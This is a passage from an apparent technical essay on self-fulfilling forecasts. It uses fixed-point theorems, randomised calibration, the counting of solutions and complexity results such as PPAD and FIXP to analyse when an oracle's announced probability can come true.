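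Only a downward jump can remove every self-consistent forecast. An upward jump can carry the curve from below the diagonal to above it, but the curve must still end at or below the diagonal, and if it never jumps downward, it has to meet the diagonal on the way. For example, suppose a fund invests in any startup whose forecast is at least 0.5, and that this raises a founder's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.7. The curve jumps upward at 0.5, and both 0.2 and 0.7 are self-consistent. A founder who gives up on hearing a low forecast also causes an upward jump, but one who stops working hard once the forecast passes 0.7 causes a downward jump, which could leave no self-consistent forecast.

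### Filling in the jump

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that give each forecast a set of possible outcomes instead of a single outcome. If every set is non-empty and convex, and the map's graph is closed, meaning that it includes its own edges, then at least one forecast lies within its own set of outcomes.

To apply the theorem to the distancing law, we draw a vertical line that joins the two parts of the graph. Forecasts below 0.5 still lead to probability 1 and forecasts above 0.5 still lead to 0, but at 0.5 we now allow every probability from 0 to 1. Since 0.5 is one of these, it is a fixed point of the filled-in map.

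A forecast of 0.5 still isn't true under the law as written, because it triggers distancing and the outbreak never happens. It would be true only if the government read the forecast and then really tossed a fair coin to decide whether to impose distancing. If the coin were biased and led to distancing 70% of the time, the probability of an outbreak would be 0.3.

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. Filling in the jump makes sense there because a player who is indifferent between two actions loses nothing by mixing them in the proportion the equilibrium requires. But the theorem doesn't give the player a reason to choose that proportion, and a civil servant applying a legal threshold isn't indifferent. Before listing a forecast that depends on such mixing, an oracle would need evidence that the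 audience responds to it with the right mixture.

A government could remove the problem by making its rule gradual, so that the probability of distancing rises linearly from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6. Between those forecasts f(p) = 3 − 5p, which is continuous, and 0.5 is self-consistent. The oracle's uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the government has a sharp threshold but, given the oracle's information, that threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of an outbreak given that information is again 3 − 5p, so 0.5 is again self-consistent.

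If the oracle then found out the exact threshold, the solution would disappear. So knowing an audience better can turn a map with a self-consistent forecast into one with none. More capable oracles will therefore not necessarily find the task easier, at least where the audience is a single contrarian reader or a fixed rule.

### Drawing the forecast by lot

The oracle can do the mixing itself by choosing its forecast at random from several values before announcing it. Forecasters have studied this idea since the 1990s. Hart (2015) gives the example of a weather forecaster who says 25% or 60% with equal probability. It also describes a theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who randomises in this way can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. Calibration means, for example, that it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%.

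Perdomo extends this to forecasts that change what they predict. In his setting the forecaster sees some features x of a case, draws a forecast p and announces it. The event then happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), with a probability that depends on x and p in any way at all. He measures the forecaster with a collection of tests. Each test c gives every case a weight c(x, p), and the forecaster passes if the weighted errors nearly cancel on average:

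|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

If the weight is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If the weight is 1 for biotech startups and 0 for all others, it makes the same comparison within biotech.

The forecaster learns to pass these tests by correcting past errors, without ever estimating the response map. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain the simplest case. Let S be the total of all past errors y − p. If S is positive, the events have happened more often than the forecasts implied, and the forecaster announces 1. Otherwise the forecaster announces 0. After the next outcome,

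new S² = old S² + 2(y − p)S + (y − p)².

The rule keeps the middle term from being positive, and the last term is at most 1, so S² is at most T after T rounds. The average error is therefore at most 1/√T, even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the forecast.

As Perdomo and Recht point out, this rule just repeats the previous outcome. Under the distancing law, it would announce 0 and an outbreak would follow, then it would announce 1 and no outbreak would follow, and so on. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be 0.5, but every forecast would be as wrong as possible. More demanding tests rule this out. For those, Perdomo uses an algorithm that gives more weight to past errors from similar cases and similar forecasts. It looks for a forecast at which the weighted total of past errors is zero, and if there is none, it announces 0 or 1. After n rounds, the forecaster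 has n rules, one from each round, and picks one at random for each new case.

The remaining error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. For ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. No method can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate in general, because even estimating a coin's bias requires that much data. The response map can have any number of jumps, but these guarantees need tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster must also make thousands of real announcements while it is still learning.

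### What a randomised forecast can be wrong about

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every such test and still be nearly useless. In his example the event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent. But suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 or 0.5 + α with equal probability, where α is very small. The first forecast is 0.01 too low and the second is 0.01 too high, so on average they match the outcomes exactly. For any test c, the weighted error is

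0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)),

which shrinks to zero with α if c is continuous.

The announcements are always close to 0.5, so the average squared error is about 0.25. That is also the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of it. Announcing any fixed forecast every time would not do noticeably worse. Announcing 0 would make the event very rare and cut the average squared error to 0.01, and announcing 1 would do equally well by making the event almost certain. Passing the tests ensures that no rival forecast from a chosen comparison class would have scored noticeably better on the outcomes that actually occurred, but the tests don't account for how a different forecast would have changed those outcomes.

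In the same example, the list of exactly self-consistent forecasts is empty, but every forecast from 0 to 1 is wrong by exactly one percentage point. With a tolerance of 0.01, the list therefore contains all of them. A person choosing from that list could bring about almost any probability by announcing a number one percentage point away from it.

In the distancing example, randomising hides a much larger error. If the oracle announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the outbreak always follows 0.49 and never follows 0.51.

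| Announcements that the test counts | Average weighted error |
|---|---|
| All of them equally | 0 |
| Those between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 |
| All of them, weighted by the number announced | −0.005 |
| Only those below 0.5 | +0.255 |
| Only those from 0.5 up | −0.255 |

Moving the two numbers closer together shrinks the third error towards zero, but the last two never fall below 0.25 in size. The lottery fails the tests that separate announcements at the government's own threshold. It is accurate for somebody who looks only at long-run averages, but anyone who hears "0.49" and knows the law can be certain of an outbreak. Neither number satisfies f(p) = p, so neither belongs on a list of forecasts that would come true.

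Randomised forecasts also don't help to find such a list where one exists. Each of the founder's three forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, is true when announced, so any lottery over them passes every test, including those with thresholds. A forecaster that passes may have settled on one of the three or on a mixture, and its success doesn't show what the alternatives were.

### Rounding, and what to do when nothing fits

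Even a continuous map can have no self-consistent forecast left once the oracle rounds. If f(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p, the only self-consistent forecast is 7/15, or 0.4666…. With two decimals, neither neighbouring forecast is exactly self-consistent, since 0.46 leads to 0.47 and 0.47 leads to 0.465. If we round the outcome as well, the answer depends on the rounding rule, because 0.465 lies halfway between 0.46 and 0.47. The forecast 0.47 is then self-consistent if we round halves up, but not if we round them to the nearest even digit. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would also miss 7/15, because it uses a fixed number of binary digits and 7/15 has no finite binary form.

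In terms of Brouwer's conditions, rounding leaves gaps between the allowed forecasts, so the set is no longer convex. How much harm this does depends on how steep the map is. Suppose neighbouring forecasts are a distance h apart and the map has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the forecast by d moves the outcome by at most L times d. Some allowed forecast lies within h/2 of the true solution. Moving to it changes the forecast by at most h/2 and the outcome by at most Lh/2, so its displacement is at most

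(1 + L)h/2.

With two decimals, this limit is 0.0075 for the map above, and the actual displacement at 0.47 is −0.005. For a map as steep as 3 − 5p, the limit is 0.03, so a continuous map that falls very steeply can be nearly as troublesome as one that jumps.

With several outcomes, the rounded probabilities must also add up to 1. In the three-road example, the only solution gives each road a probability of one third, which two decimals can't express exactly. The city could announce 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, and no road's probability would be wrong by more than 0.01.

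When no allowed forecast is exactly self-consistent, the oracle can give one with the smallest displacement. If forecasts are rounded, at least one such forecast exists because there are only finitely many candidates. The oracle should report the displacement along with the forecast, since even the smallest may be large. The smallest displacement is 0.005 for 0.7 − 0.5p, 0.1 for the students and 0.5 for the distancing law. For the distancing law, even the best available forecast is worthless, and the oracle would do better to give a conditional forecast.

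This fallback also reports too few forecasts for somebody who wants to choose among them. If the founder's estimated curve is too low by 0.005, an oracle that minimised the estimated displacement would report only the bleak forecast near 0.09. The founder would never hear of a far better forecast, 0.853, because its estimated displacement would be −0.0004, which is only 0.04 percentage points from zero.

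## Working out how many self-consistent forecasts there can be

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast when the response map is continuous, but it puts no upper limit on the number. The ring road example has one and the founder example has three. Other response maps have thousands, and for some, every number in an interval is a self-consistent forecast. If there is only one, the person has no choice to make, and if there are infinitely many, no oracle can print them all.

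### When there is only one

Suppose p and q are both self-consistent. Then f leaves both of them where they are, so f(p) and f(q) are exactly as far apart as p and q. But if the Lipschitz constant L is below 1, f brings any two different forecasts closer together:

|p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|.

With L below 1, this is possible only if the distance is zero, so p and q are the same forecast. The argument works for any number of outcomes. Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Oesterheld and colleagues apply to forecasts, also guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists and that repeated correction leads to it from any starting point, because each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most L.

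A small L also shows how far a wrong forecast is from the right one. The distance from p to the solution p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Since p* = f(p*), the second distance is at most L|p − p*|. Oesterheld and colleagues rearrange this to get

|p − p*| ≤ |f(p) − p| / (1 − L).

If L is 0.6 and a forecast's displacement is 0.12, the solution is within 0.3 of that forecast. If L is 0.99, the same displacement only places the solution within 12, which is no help because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

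For a single event, a smooth response map f has only one self-consistent forecast if its slope is below 1 everywhere, even if it falls as steeply as 1.1 − 1.2p. This is because f rises by exactly q − p between any two self-consistent forecasts p and q, so its average slope there is 1. Heitzig expects that a question will typically have several self-consistent answers. With one event and a smooth map, that can happen only if the audience reinforces forecasts so strongly that, over some range, raising the announced probability by a point raises the real probability by at least a point.

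The founder's curve meets this condition only narrowly, with a steepest slope of about 1.33 at a forecast of 0.66. Suppose 30% of her prospects depended on people who ignore the oracle and whose behaviour would give her a 0.4 chance. Her response map would become 0.7f(p) + 0.12, with a steepest slope of 0.93, and the only self-consistent forecast would be about 0.25. So if fewer people listened to the oracle, she would lose the two good forecasts and have no choice to make.

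### Why the count is usually finite and odd

Suppose that f(0) is above 0, f(1) is below 1, and the curve of f crosses the diagonal wherever they meet, with a slope other than 1. The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Each crossing takes it from one side to the other, so it crosses an odd number of times.

The number of crossings is also finite. If there were infinitely many solutions between 0 and 1, they would bunch up around some forecast, which would itself be a solution because f is continuous. The average slope of f between any two solutions is 1, so the slope at that forecast would also be 1, which we assumed never happens.

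*The Lefschetz fixed-point formula* (2016) states that the number of solutions with slope below 1 minus the number with slope above 1 is always 1. The founder has two of the first kind and one of the second. The difference is always 1 because a flat curve has a single solution, with slope 0, and as we gradually bend it into another curve, solutions appear and disappear in pairs, one of each kind.

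An oracle can use this to partly check whether its list is complete. If it has found an even number of solutions, it has missed at least one. If it has found only 0.8, where the founder's curve crosses upwards, there must be at least two more. But if it has found only 0.1, its list passes the check even though 0.8 and 0.9 are missing.

The check can fail when the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it. If we lower the founder's whole curve, her two upper solutions merge into one just before they disappear, and at that point she has two solutions in total. The check can also fail when a forecast of 0 or 1 is self-consistent. Suppose a project needs two backers, and each joins independently with the announced probability. Then f(p) = p², and the self-consistent forecasts are 0 and 1.

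Such exceptions are rare in a precise mathematical sense that economists have relied on for decades. A market is in equilibrium at prices where excess demand is zero, much as a forecast is self-consistent where its displacement is zero. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, recounts that economists first hoped for a single equilibrium, found this too demanding, and settled for equilibria that are separate from one another and move smoothly when the economy changes. Otherwise, the slightest error in the data could lead to an entirely different set of predictions. Using a theorem of Arthur Sard, he shows that, under suitable conditions, the economies without this property have measure zero, so an economy picked at random would almost never be one of them. All the others have finitely many equilibria. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite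 in number* (2025) extends the finiteness result to typical members of the exceptional group.

The same reasoning applies to smooth response maps, but "typical" here means typical of all possible maps, and real audiences aren't a random draw from those. People make rules, and a simple rule such as "fund each startup in line with its forecast" can produce the kind of map that a random draw would almost never give.

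### Several outcomes

The subtraction still works with three or more outcomes, although there is no diagonal to cross. Each separate solution gets a whole number called its index, which depends on how f behaves nearby. For one event, the index is +1 if the slope is below 1 and −1 if it is above. For more outcomes, we subtract the slope in each independent direction from 1 and multiply the results. The index is the sign of the product, as long as the product isn't zero. (If the directions affect one another, we use a determinant instead of the product.) Solomon Lefschetz's theorem of 1926 implies that, for any continuous map of the simplex to itself whose solutions are all separate, the indices add up to 1. If every index is +1 or −1, the number of solutions is therefore odd.

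An example shows how this works. Two firms must agree on one of three technical standards. Each picks a standard at random using the announced probabilities, and they pick again until their choices match. The probability that they end up with standard i is then

fᵢ(p) = pᵢ² / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²).

If pᵢ isn't zero, setting fᵢ(p) = pᵢ gives pᵢ = p₁² + p₂² + p₃². The right-hand side is the same for every standard, so all standards with a nonzero chance must have the same chance. There are therefore seven self-consistent forecasts: three that give one standard a chance of 1, three that give two standards a chance of 1/2 each, and one that gives all three a chance of 1/3 each.

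Six of these lie on the edge of the simplex, where working out the index takes more care. To avoid this, suppose that 1% of the time the firms choose one of the three standards at random. There are still seven solutions, all now inside the simplex.

| Solutions | Slopes in the two directions | Index of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three near certainty | Both near 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Three near an even split between two standards | One near 0, one near 2 | −1 | −3 |
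| One with a third each | Both 1.98 | +1 | +1 |

The totals add up to 1, as the theorem requires.

The number of self-consistent forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. If the firms never give up, every non-empty group of standards has its own self-consistent forecast, so n standards give 2ⁿ − 1 forecasts, which is 1,023 for ten standards and more than a million for twenty. This map has a simple formula, but for an arbitrary map, even counting the self-consistent forecasts can be very hard.

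### Intervals of solutions

Suppose investors can move a startup's chance of success anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, and they give it just enough support to make that chance match the forecast whenever they can. Then f(p) = p for every p from 0.2 to 0.7, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. Forecasts below 0.2 lead to a chance of 0.2, and forecasts above 0.7 lead to a chance of 0.7. The founder could therefore choose any chance of success from 0.2 to 0.7.

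An oracle that chose for her would probably pick one end of the interval. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on which Oesterheld and colleagues based their paper, proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any self-consistent forecast, either all the higher self-consistent forecasts score better or all the lower ones do. The best-scoring self-consistent forecast therefore can't be in the middle of an interval. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.21 at 0.7, so the oracle would prefer 0.2. The post also shows that some other proper scoring rules always favour the higher probability, and under those it would prefer 0.7.

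Continua also arise with more outcomes. Suppose a factory will go to town A or town B, although many people expect it to go to town C. Any probability announced for A or B fulfils itself. Any probability announced for C goes half to A and half to B, because C's supporters split evenly once it drops out. If the forecast gives the towns probabilities a, b and c, then

f(a, b, c) = (a + c/2, b + c/2, 0).

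The last entry forces c to be 0 in any self-consistent forecast. The other two equations then become a = a and b = b, which are always true. So every forecast that divides all the probability between A and B, in any proportion, is self-consistent. If somebody announces 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the real probabilities become 0.45, 0.55 and 0, which form a self-consistent forecast.

On a diagram of the simplex, the solutions form the edge that joins "certainly A" to "certainly B". An oracle can describe this infinite set by giving the two endpoints and adding that every mixture of them also works. Every mixture works because the map is linear, meaning that announcing a mixture of two forecasts produces the same mixture of their results. If both forecasts reproduce themselves, so does the mixture. The founder's map isn't linear, since an equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which leads to 0.417.

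### Linear maps in general

We can write any linear map of the simplex to itself as a table M with a column for each outcome. Column j gives the probabilities that would follow if the oracle announced outcome j with certainty. The self-consistent forecasts are the solutions of

Mp = p, with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

These are linear equations and inequalities, so the solutions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a point, a line segment or a triangle. Linear programming is a standard method for maximising a quantity over such a shape without listing every solution. For example, it can find the highest probability that any self-consistent forecast gives to town A, or the self-consistent forecast with the highest expected number of jobs.

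The polytope also has at most n corners for n outcomes, because each corner is a forecast over a group of outcomes that lead only to one another, and no two of these groups overlap. In the factory example, A forms one group and B another, while C belongs to neither because all its probability eventually moves elsewhere. When only one such group exists, the polytope is a single point. Heitzig plots three linear maps, each with three outcomes. Repeated correction spirals towards the solution in one, zigzags across it in another, and approaches it from one side in the third.

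For linear maps, an oracle can compute the complete set of self-consistent forecasts and report it briefly, even when the set is infinite. But linear maps offer little choice for a single event, because a straight line other than the diagonal crosses the diagonal at most once.

### Any closed set is possible

Without linearity, the set of self-consistent forecasts can have almost any shape. It is non-empty by Brouwer's theorem. It is also closed by continuity, meaning that if a sequence of self-consistent forecasts approaches a limit, the limit is self-consistent too. There are no other restrictions, because every non-empty closed set of forecasts is the solution set of some continuous response map.

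The result goes back to Herbert Robbins, who proved it for a solid ball of any dimension. Ward (1973), in *Fixed Point Sets*, gives a construction that covers every convex set, including the simplex. Let K be the set we want, pick any forecast k in K, and let t be the distance from p to the nearest member of K, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Then define

f(p) = (1 − t)p + tk.

If p belongs to K, then t is 0 and the forecast doesn't change. Any other forecast moves part of the way towards k, so it isn't self-consistent. Suppose K consists of the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 and the single forecast 0.6, and k = 0.6. A forecast of 0.25 is in K, so it leads to 0.25. A forecast of 0.5 is 0.1 away from K, so it moves a tenth of the way to 0.6 and leads to 0.51.

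The maps that do this needn't be steep. Multiplying t by a small number weakens the pull towards k but keeps the same solutions, and it brings the Lipschitz constant as close to 1 as we like. For a single event, the possibilities therefore change abruptly as the constant passes 1.

| Smallest Lipschitz constant for f | Possible sets of self-consistent forecasts for one event |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | One forecast |
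| Exactly 1 | One forecast or an unbroken interval |
| Any fixed value above 1 | Any non-empty closed set |

In the middle case, if two forecasts p and q are self-consistent, then so is every forecast between them. If x lies between p and q, then f(x) can be no further from p than x is, and no further from q than x is, so f(x) must equal x.

An oracle that knows only that f is continuous, or that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.01, therefore can't rule out any closed set in advance as the set of self-consistent forecasts. An upper bound on how strongly people react guarantees that there is only one self-consistent forecast if the bound is low enough. Otherwise, the oracle can infer very little from it about what the list will look like.

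### How easily a continuum disappears

If f(p) = p everywhere, every forecast is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues alter this map by adding a slight pull towards one forecast p*:

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

The displacement is α(p* − p). For any positive α, however small, this is zero only at p*, so every other solution disappears.

Suppose α is 0.01 and p* is 0.7. A founder who hears 0.2 has a real chance of 0.205. To distinguish 0.205 from 0.2 by two standard errors, the oracle would have to announce 0.2 to about 25,600 identical startups. In practice, nobody could tell whether she had only one self-consistent forecast or could choose any number. Small errors move isolated solutions and sometimes delete a pair of them, as in the founder's case, but here a tiny error reduces the list from every number to just one.

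The factory example is just as sensitive to small effects. Suppose 1% of the probability announced for A shifts to B, and 2% of the probability announced for B shifts to A. The two shifts balance only when A has twice B's probability, so the one self-consistent forecast is two thirds for A and one third for B. The answer would be the same if the shifts were one in a million and two in a million. In that case, an oracle restricted to exactly self-consistent forecasts would give a single answer that depended on the ratio of two effects too small to measure, and people would never learn that any split between A and B would be almost exactly self-consistent.

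Therefore, even when only one forecast is self-consistent, others can be nearly accurate. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, f rises from 0.024 at p = 0 to 0.8 at p = 0.8, with a slope of 0.97, and then stays level. Only 0.8 is self-consistent, but every forecast below it is off by at most 2.4 percentage points.

The earlier remedy of listing every forecast within a tolerance also works here. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a pull towards 0.7, the list is the same whether α is 0 or 0.01, because the displacement is at most 0.007.

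### What a list can mean when the set is infinite

For one event, a closed set consists of separate points and closed intervals. If there are finitely many of these pieces, an oracle can list them all, giving each interval by its endpoints, as in "anything from 0.2 to 0.3, or 0.6". But Robbins's theorem also allows maps whose solutions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for which the list would be infinite.

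The pieces are harder to describe when there are more outcomes. If the map is linear, listing the corners is enough. Otherwise, the self-consistent forecasts for three outcomes could form a circle around the point that gives each outcome a probability of one third, and a circle has no endpoints or corners. Counting the pieces can also mislead. In the factory example, the solutions form a single piece that runs from certainty of A to certainty of B, which are opposite results for the residents. Showing them only one forecast from each piece would hide the choice they care about most.

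The remaining option is a grid of representatives. The oracle considers only forecasts in round numbers and reports those close to some self-consistent forecast. If f isn't too steep, each reported forecast will itself be nearly self-consistent. This works for a set of any shape, but the number of candidates depends heavily on the number of outcomes. A forecast in whole percentages divides 100 percentage points among n outcomes. We can picture this as a row of 100 counters with n − 1 dividers between the outcomes' shares, so the number of forecasts is the number of ways to choose n − 1 positions out of 100 + n − 1.

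| Outcomes | Forecasts in steps of ten points | Forecasts in steps of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 66 | 5,151 |
| 6 | 3,003 | about 97 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | about 4.26 trillion |

For one event, a person could look through all 101 forecasts. For ten outcomes, there are 4.26 trillion forecasts, and a computer that checked a million a second would take 49 days. Every one of them can be a solution, as happens when f(p) = p everywhere. A person reading one solution a second would then need about 135,000 years to read them all, although the ten corners of the simplex describe the same set completely.

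## What it costs to find one self-consistent forecast

Even when a self-consistent forecast is guaranteed to exist, the oracle has to find it. How much work that takes depends partly on whether the oracle looks for an exact solution, a forecast close to an exact solution, or a forecast with a small displacement.

The last two goals differ because a forecast can be almost exactly right and still be far from any solution. With the founder's curve lowered by 0.005, a forecast of 0.853 is almost exactly right, but the only solution is near 0.09. A forecast close to a solution can have a large displacement only if the map is very steep.

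Readers mostly need a forecast with a small displacement. This is the easiest of the three goals, but it can still be infeasible when there are many outcomes.

### When the search is easy

For one event, bisection finds a self-consistent forecast quickly, however strongly people react. The displacement can't be negative at a forecast of 0 or positive at a forecast of 1. The oracle computes it at 0.5. A solution lies in the upper half if the displacement is positive and in the lower half if it is negative. The oracle keeps that half and repeats the test at its midpoint. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 0.001, and twenty narrow it to less than a millionth.

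In the founder's case, the displacement at 0.5 is negative, so the oracle discards the upper half, which contains 0.8 and 0.9, and ends at 0.1. If a programmer had set it to start at 0.85, where the displacement is slightly positive, it would have ended at 0.9. The starting value would then be an accidental tiebreaker of the kind Hudson and Treutlein describe.

Bisection needs a scale with two ends, so it doesn't extend directly to several outcomes. Repeated correction does, if the Lipschitz constant L is below 1. After k rounds, the distance to the solution is at most Lᵏ times the initial distance. If the first forecast is off by as much as 1, the forecast is guaranteed to be within 0.001 of the solution once Lᵏ is at most 0.001.

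| Lipschitz constant | Rounds of correction needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 |

These counts don't depend on the number of outcomes. Even 6,905 evaluations of an estimated response map are usually practical for a computer. The counts no longer apply once L reaches 1.

### Exact solutions that no program can compute

An oracle often can't write out an exact solution in full. Suppose the ring road jams unless two navigation apps both send drivers elsewhere, and each app does so independently with probability p, the announced probability of a jam. The road then jams with probability f(p) = 1 − p², so the self-consistent forecast is (√5 − 1)/2, or 0.618034…, whose digits never end or repeat. This isn't a problem, because a program can print as many digits as anyone wants. Mathematicians call such a number computable.

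Every computable response map for one event has a computable solution, but this isn't true for three outcomes. In 1963 the logician V. P. Orevkov constructed a computable map of a square that moves every computable point. His map was defined only at computable points, but in 1985 Baigger constructed one that is computable and continuous on the whole square. By Brouwer's theorem, Baigger's map has fixed points, but no program can print the coordinates of any of them. A program can bend the square into the triangle of forecasts for three outcomes, so some computable response maps on that triangle also have solutions but no computable ones.

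The constructions rely on the fact that a program can list intervals that cover every computable number between 0 and 1 but leave at least half of that range uncovered. It runs all possible programs side by side and, when program number k has printed enough digits of a number between 0 and 1, puts an interval of length 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ around that number. The lengths add up to at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is one half. One can then build the map gradually, as the intervals appear, so that it moves every point whose coordinates they cover and has fixed points only among the remaining points.

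Given such a map, an oracle could still find forecasts with small displacement by checking finer and finer grids. But it could never turn those forecasts into a sequence that converges to one solution at a known rate.

Even for one event, no single program finds a solution for every map. In the earlier example, investors make any forecast from 0.2 to 0.7 come true. If the whole curve were higher by a tiny amount e, the only solution would be 0.7 + e, and if it were lower by e, the only solution would be 0.2 − e. A program that has computed f to a hundred digits can't distinguish these cases if e is too small to affect those digits, so it can't safely output even the first digit of a solution. Although the program can't locate the solution, every forecast from 0.2 to 0.7 has a displacement of at most e, and any of them would satisfy a reader.

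### Getting close to an exact solution

In 2010 Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined FIXP, a class of problems that matches the difficulty of the first two goals for maps with a reasonably short formula. A problem belongs to FIXP if solving it amounts to finding a fixed point of a map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players is among the hardest problems in FIXP. A Nash equilibrium is a kind of self-consistent forecast, because if every player hears how the others will play, none gains by deviating.

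A short formula can produce a very small number. For example, squaring 1/2 ten times gives 1 divided by a 309-digit number. If such a quantity determines whether the investors' curve lies just above or just below the diagonal, it also determines whether the solution is near 0.7 or near 0.2. The oracle would have to compute f to more than 300 digits to distinguish the two cases, and each further squaring would double the number of digits.

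Etessami and Yannakakis showed that getting within any fixed distance less than 1/2 of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether one sum of square roots is larger than another. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787. Longer sums can be much closer together, and nobody has proved that a manageable number of digits is always enough to separate them. The known general methods for getting close to a fixed point in FIXP use a reasonable amount of memory but may take exponential time.

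If the formula never multiplies or divides one variable by another, the tiny numbers can't arise in this way. Solutions are then ordinary fractions, and the class shrinks to PPAD, which also describes the search for small displacement.

### Colouring forecasts and following a path

PPAD grew out of a proof of Brouwer's theorem that uses Emanuel Sperner's colouring argument. We can see how the argument works in the three-road example, where the probabilities announced for north, east and west become the real chances for east, west and north, respectively.

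The simplex is a triangle whose corners are the forecasts "certainly north", "certainly east" and "certainly west". We can divide it into small triangles whose corners are forecasts with probabilities that are multiples of 10%, and colour each of these forecasts by a road whose probability would fall if the city announced that forecast. Unless the forecast is self-consistent, some road's probability must fall, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the announcement.

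A road with an announced probability of 0 can't fall any further. The corner "certainly north" therefore has the colour north, and no forecast on the side between north and east has the colour west. Sperner's lemma says that, under these rules, at least one small triangle has corners of all three colours. Here it is the one in the middle:

| Announced (north, east, west) | Result | Colour |
|---|---|---|
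| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | north |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | east |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | west |

The true solution, one third for each road, lies inside this triangle. In general, a three-coloured triangle need not contain a solution, but every forecast in it has a small displacement. Each road's probability decreases at one of the corners, and the other forecasts in the triangle are close to that corner, so the probability can't increase by much at any of them. If neighbouring forecasts differ by at most h in any one probability, the increase is at most (1 + L)h. The three changes sum to zero, so no probability decreases by more than 2(1 + L)h. With L = 2 and steps of a tenth of a percentage point, no probability is wrong by more than 0.006.

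To find a three-coloured triangle, we can treat each small triangle as a room and each side with one north corner and one east corner as a door.

1. A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room with only north and east corners has two, and every other room has none.
2. Doors to the outside exist only on the side of the big triangle between north and east. The colours along that side start with north and end with east, so they change an odd number of times, and the number of outside doors is odd.
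3. Enter by an outside door. If the room has a second door, leave by it, and carry on in the same way.
4. The walk can't return to a room it has already passed through, because that room would need a third door. So it ends in a three-coloured room or leaves by another outside door.
5. Walks that leave again use up the outside doors in pairs. Since their number is odd, at least one walk must end in a three-coloured room.

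In 1967 Herbert Scarf turned a similar argument into an algorithm, and economists have used such methods to compute market equilibria. The walk can be long, though, because it can pass through a large share of the rooms. If each side of the big triangle has m steps, there are m² rooms, and with n outcomes there are mⁿ⁻¹.

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined an abstract version of this walk that doesn't involve geometry. It takes place on a directed graph with up to 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two short programs compute the next point and the previous one. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. This problem is called End-of-Line, and PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into it. An answer always exists, since a path that starts must end somewhere, but following the arrows could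 take 2ⁿ steps. Nobody knows whether one can always find a shortcut by reading the two programs.

PPAD-hardness is therefore a different sort of evidence from the more familiar NP-hardness. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete (among the hardest problems in PPAD), and pointed out that NP-hardness doesn't fit problems in which every instance has a solution. If P equalled NP, PPAD problems would be easy too, but they could turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different.

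Finding even a roughly self-consistent forecast can be hard. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that the first proofs showed hardness only for exponentially small errors, and that later ones extended it to errors that shrink slowly as the game grows. Researchers then showed that for games with many players, the problem can be PPAD-hard even with a fixed error, such as one percentage point. Two-player games are an exception, because a faster method exists for them.

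### How many forecasts the oracle must try

PPAD-hardness assumes that no clever shortcut exists. A different kind of result needs no such assumption. Suppose the oracle can't inspect the formula for f and can only submit a forecast p and receive f(p), perhaps because a large simulation of the audience computes it. In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that the number of submissions can be exponential. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state the bound as follows. For forecasts with d ≥ 3 dimensions and a tolerance of ε, any method can need at least

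c((1/ε − 10)K)ᵈ⁻²

submissions, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the displacement and c is a fixed number. A forecast that gives separate probabilities for d events has d dimensions. With K = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, each extra event multiplies the bound by 90.

The proof uses a map whose only solution is at the far end of a long, winding tube hidden in the space of forecasts. Outside the tube, the map pushes every forecast in much the same direction. Submitting a forecast shows how the map behaves only near that forecast, so the search has to trace the tube more or less piece by piece.

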